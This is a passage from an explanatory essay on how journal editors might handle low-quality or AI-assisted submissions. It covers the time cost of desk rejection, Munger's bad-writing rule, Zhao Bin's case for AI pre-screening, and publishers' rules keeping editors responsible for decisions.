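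Suppose a desk decision takes ten minutes, so handling a paper through review takes the editor 200 minutes. A journal adds a quality check to 1,000 papers that would otherwise go to reviewers, and the check correctly rejects 100 of them. The editor avoids 100 × 200 = 20,000 minutes of work, so the check saves time overall if it takes less than 20 minutes per paper. If each rejected paper would also have taken three reviewers three hours each, the work avoided rises to 74,000 minutes, and the check can take up to 74 minutes per paper.

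The objection is therefore weaker when a journal counts its reviewers' time or receives many bad papers. If the check rejected 400 of the 1,000 papers, it would save the editor time as long as it took less than 80 minutes per paper. But the editor does all the extra reading, while much of the benefit goes to the reviewers. The calculation also assumes that the check rejects no good papers, which becomes less likely as the editor reads faster.

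Munger proposes that editors desk-reject papers for bad writing, which they can see quickly, without having to mention AI or prove anything about its use. Munger is now much less likely to review for journals that won't do this. For a special issue of the journal *JQD*, Munger and the other editors assume that authors will use AI at every stage, but require them to verify the output and submit good prose.

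This would have dealt with the three papers Munger received, but probably not with the ones Wexler describes, where good prose hides a weak argument. It could also harm researchers with sound results who write awkward English. Munger's rule would give them a strong incentive to polish their papers with an LLM, and a strict authorship rule might then disqualify those papers. An editor can reduce the harm by asking for a rewrite when the study looks worthwhile.

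### Could AI do the first reading?

Another way to reduce the burden of quality checks is to give more of the work to AI. In July 2026 H. Holden Thorp, editor in chief of *Science*, argued in an editorial that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied in *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (ten arguments against the *Science* editor's view of AI), proposing that AI do the rough screening and look for suspicious patterns while people judge originality and ethics. Reviewers could then handle more papers. Zhao considers the pressure to publish the real cause of poor papers, and treats it as a separate problem for universities to fix.

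Zhao Bin accuses Thorp of treating AI's present faults as permanent, a fair warning in a field that changes this fast. But Zhao makes the same mistake about detectors, calling them very inaccurate and citing OpenAI's decision to close its own in July 2023, three years and several detector generations earlier.

Elsevier already uses AI to check that submissions are complete, find duplicates, suggest reviewers and compare a paper's subject with the journal's scope, but editors remain responsible for the decision. Springer Nature likewise forbids delegating editorial responsibility to AI. At either publisher, a program could prioritize doubtful papers for review, but a person would have to reject them.

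It is less certain how well AI could judge the research itself. SciSlop's scores correlated only weakly with reviewers' ratings, and AI involvement in the ICLR reviews was associated with higher scores, so an AI screener might be too generous to fluent papers. It would be safer for the program to list specific problems, such as a claim with no matching result, for the editor to check. A journal could test this on a secure system, using a few hundred submissions from before ChatGPT, and count how many of the papers it eventually published would have failed the first reading.
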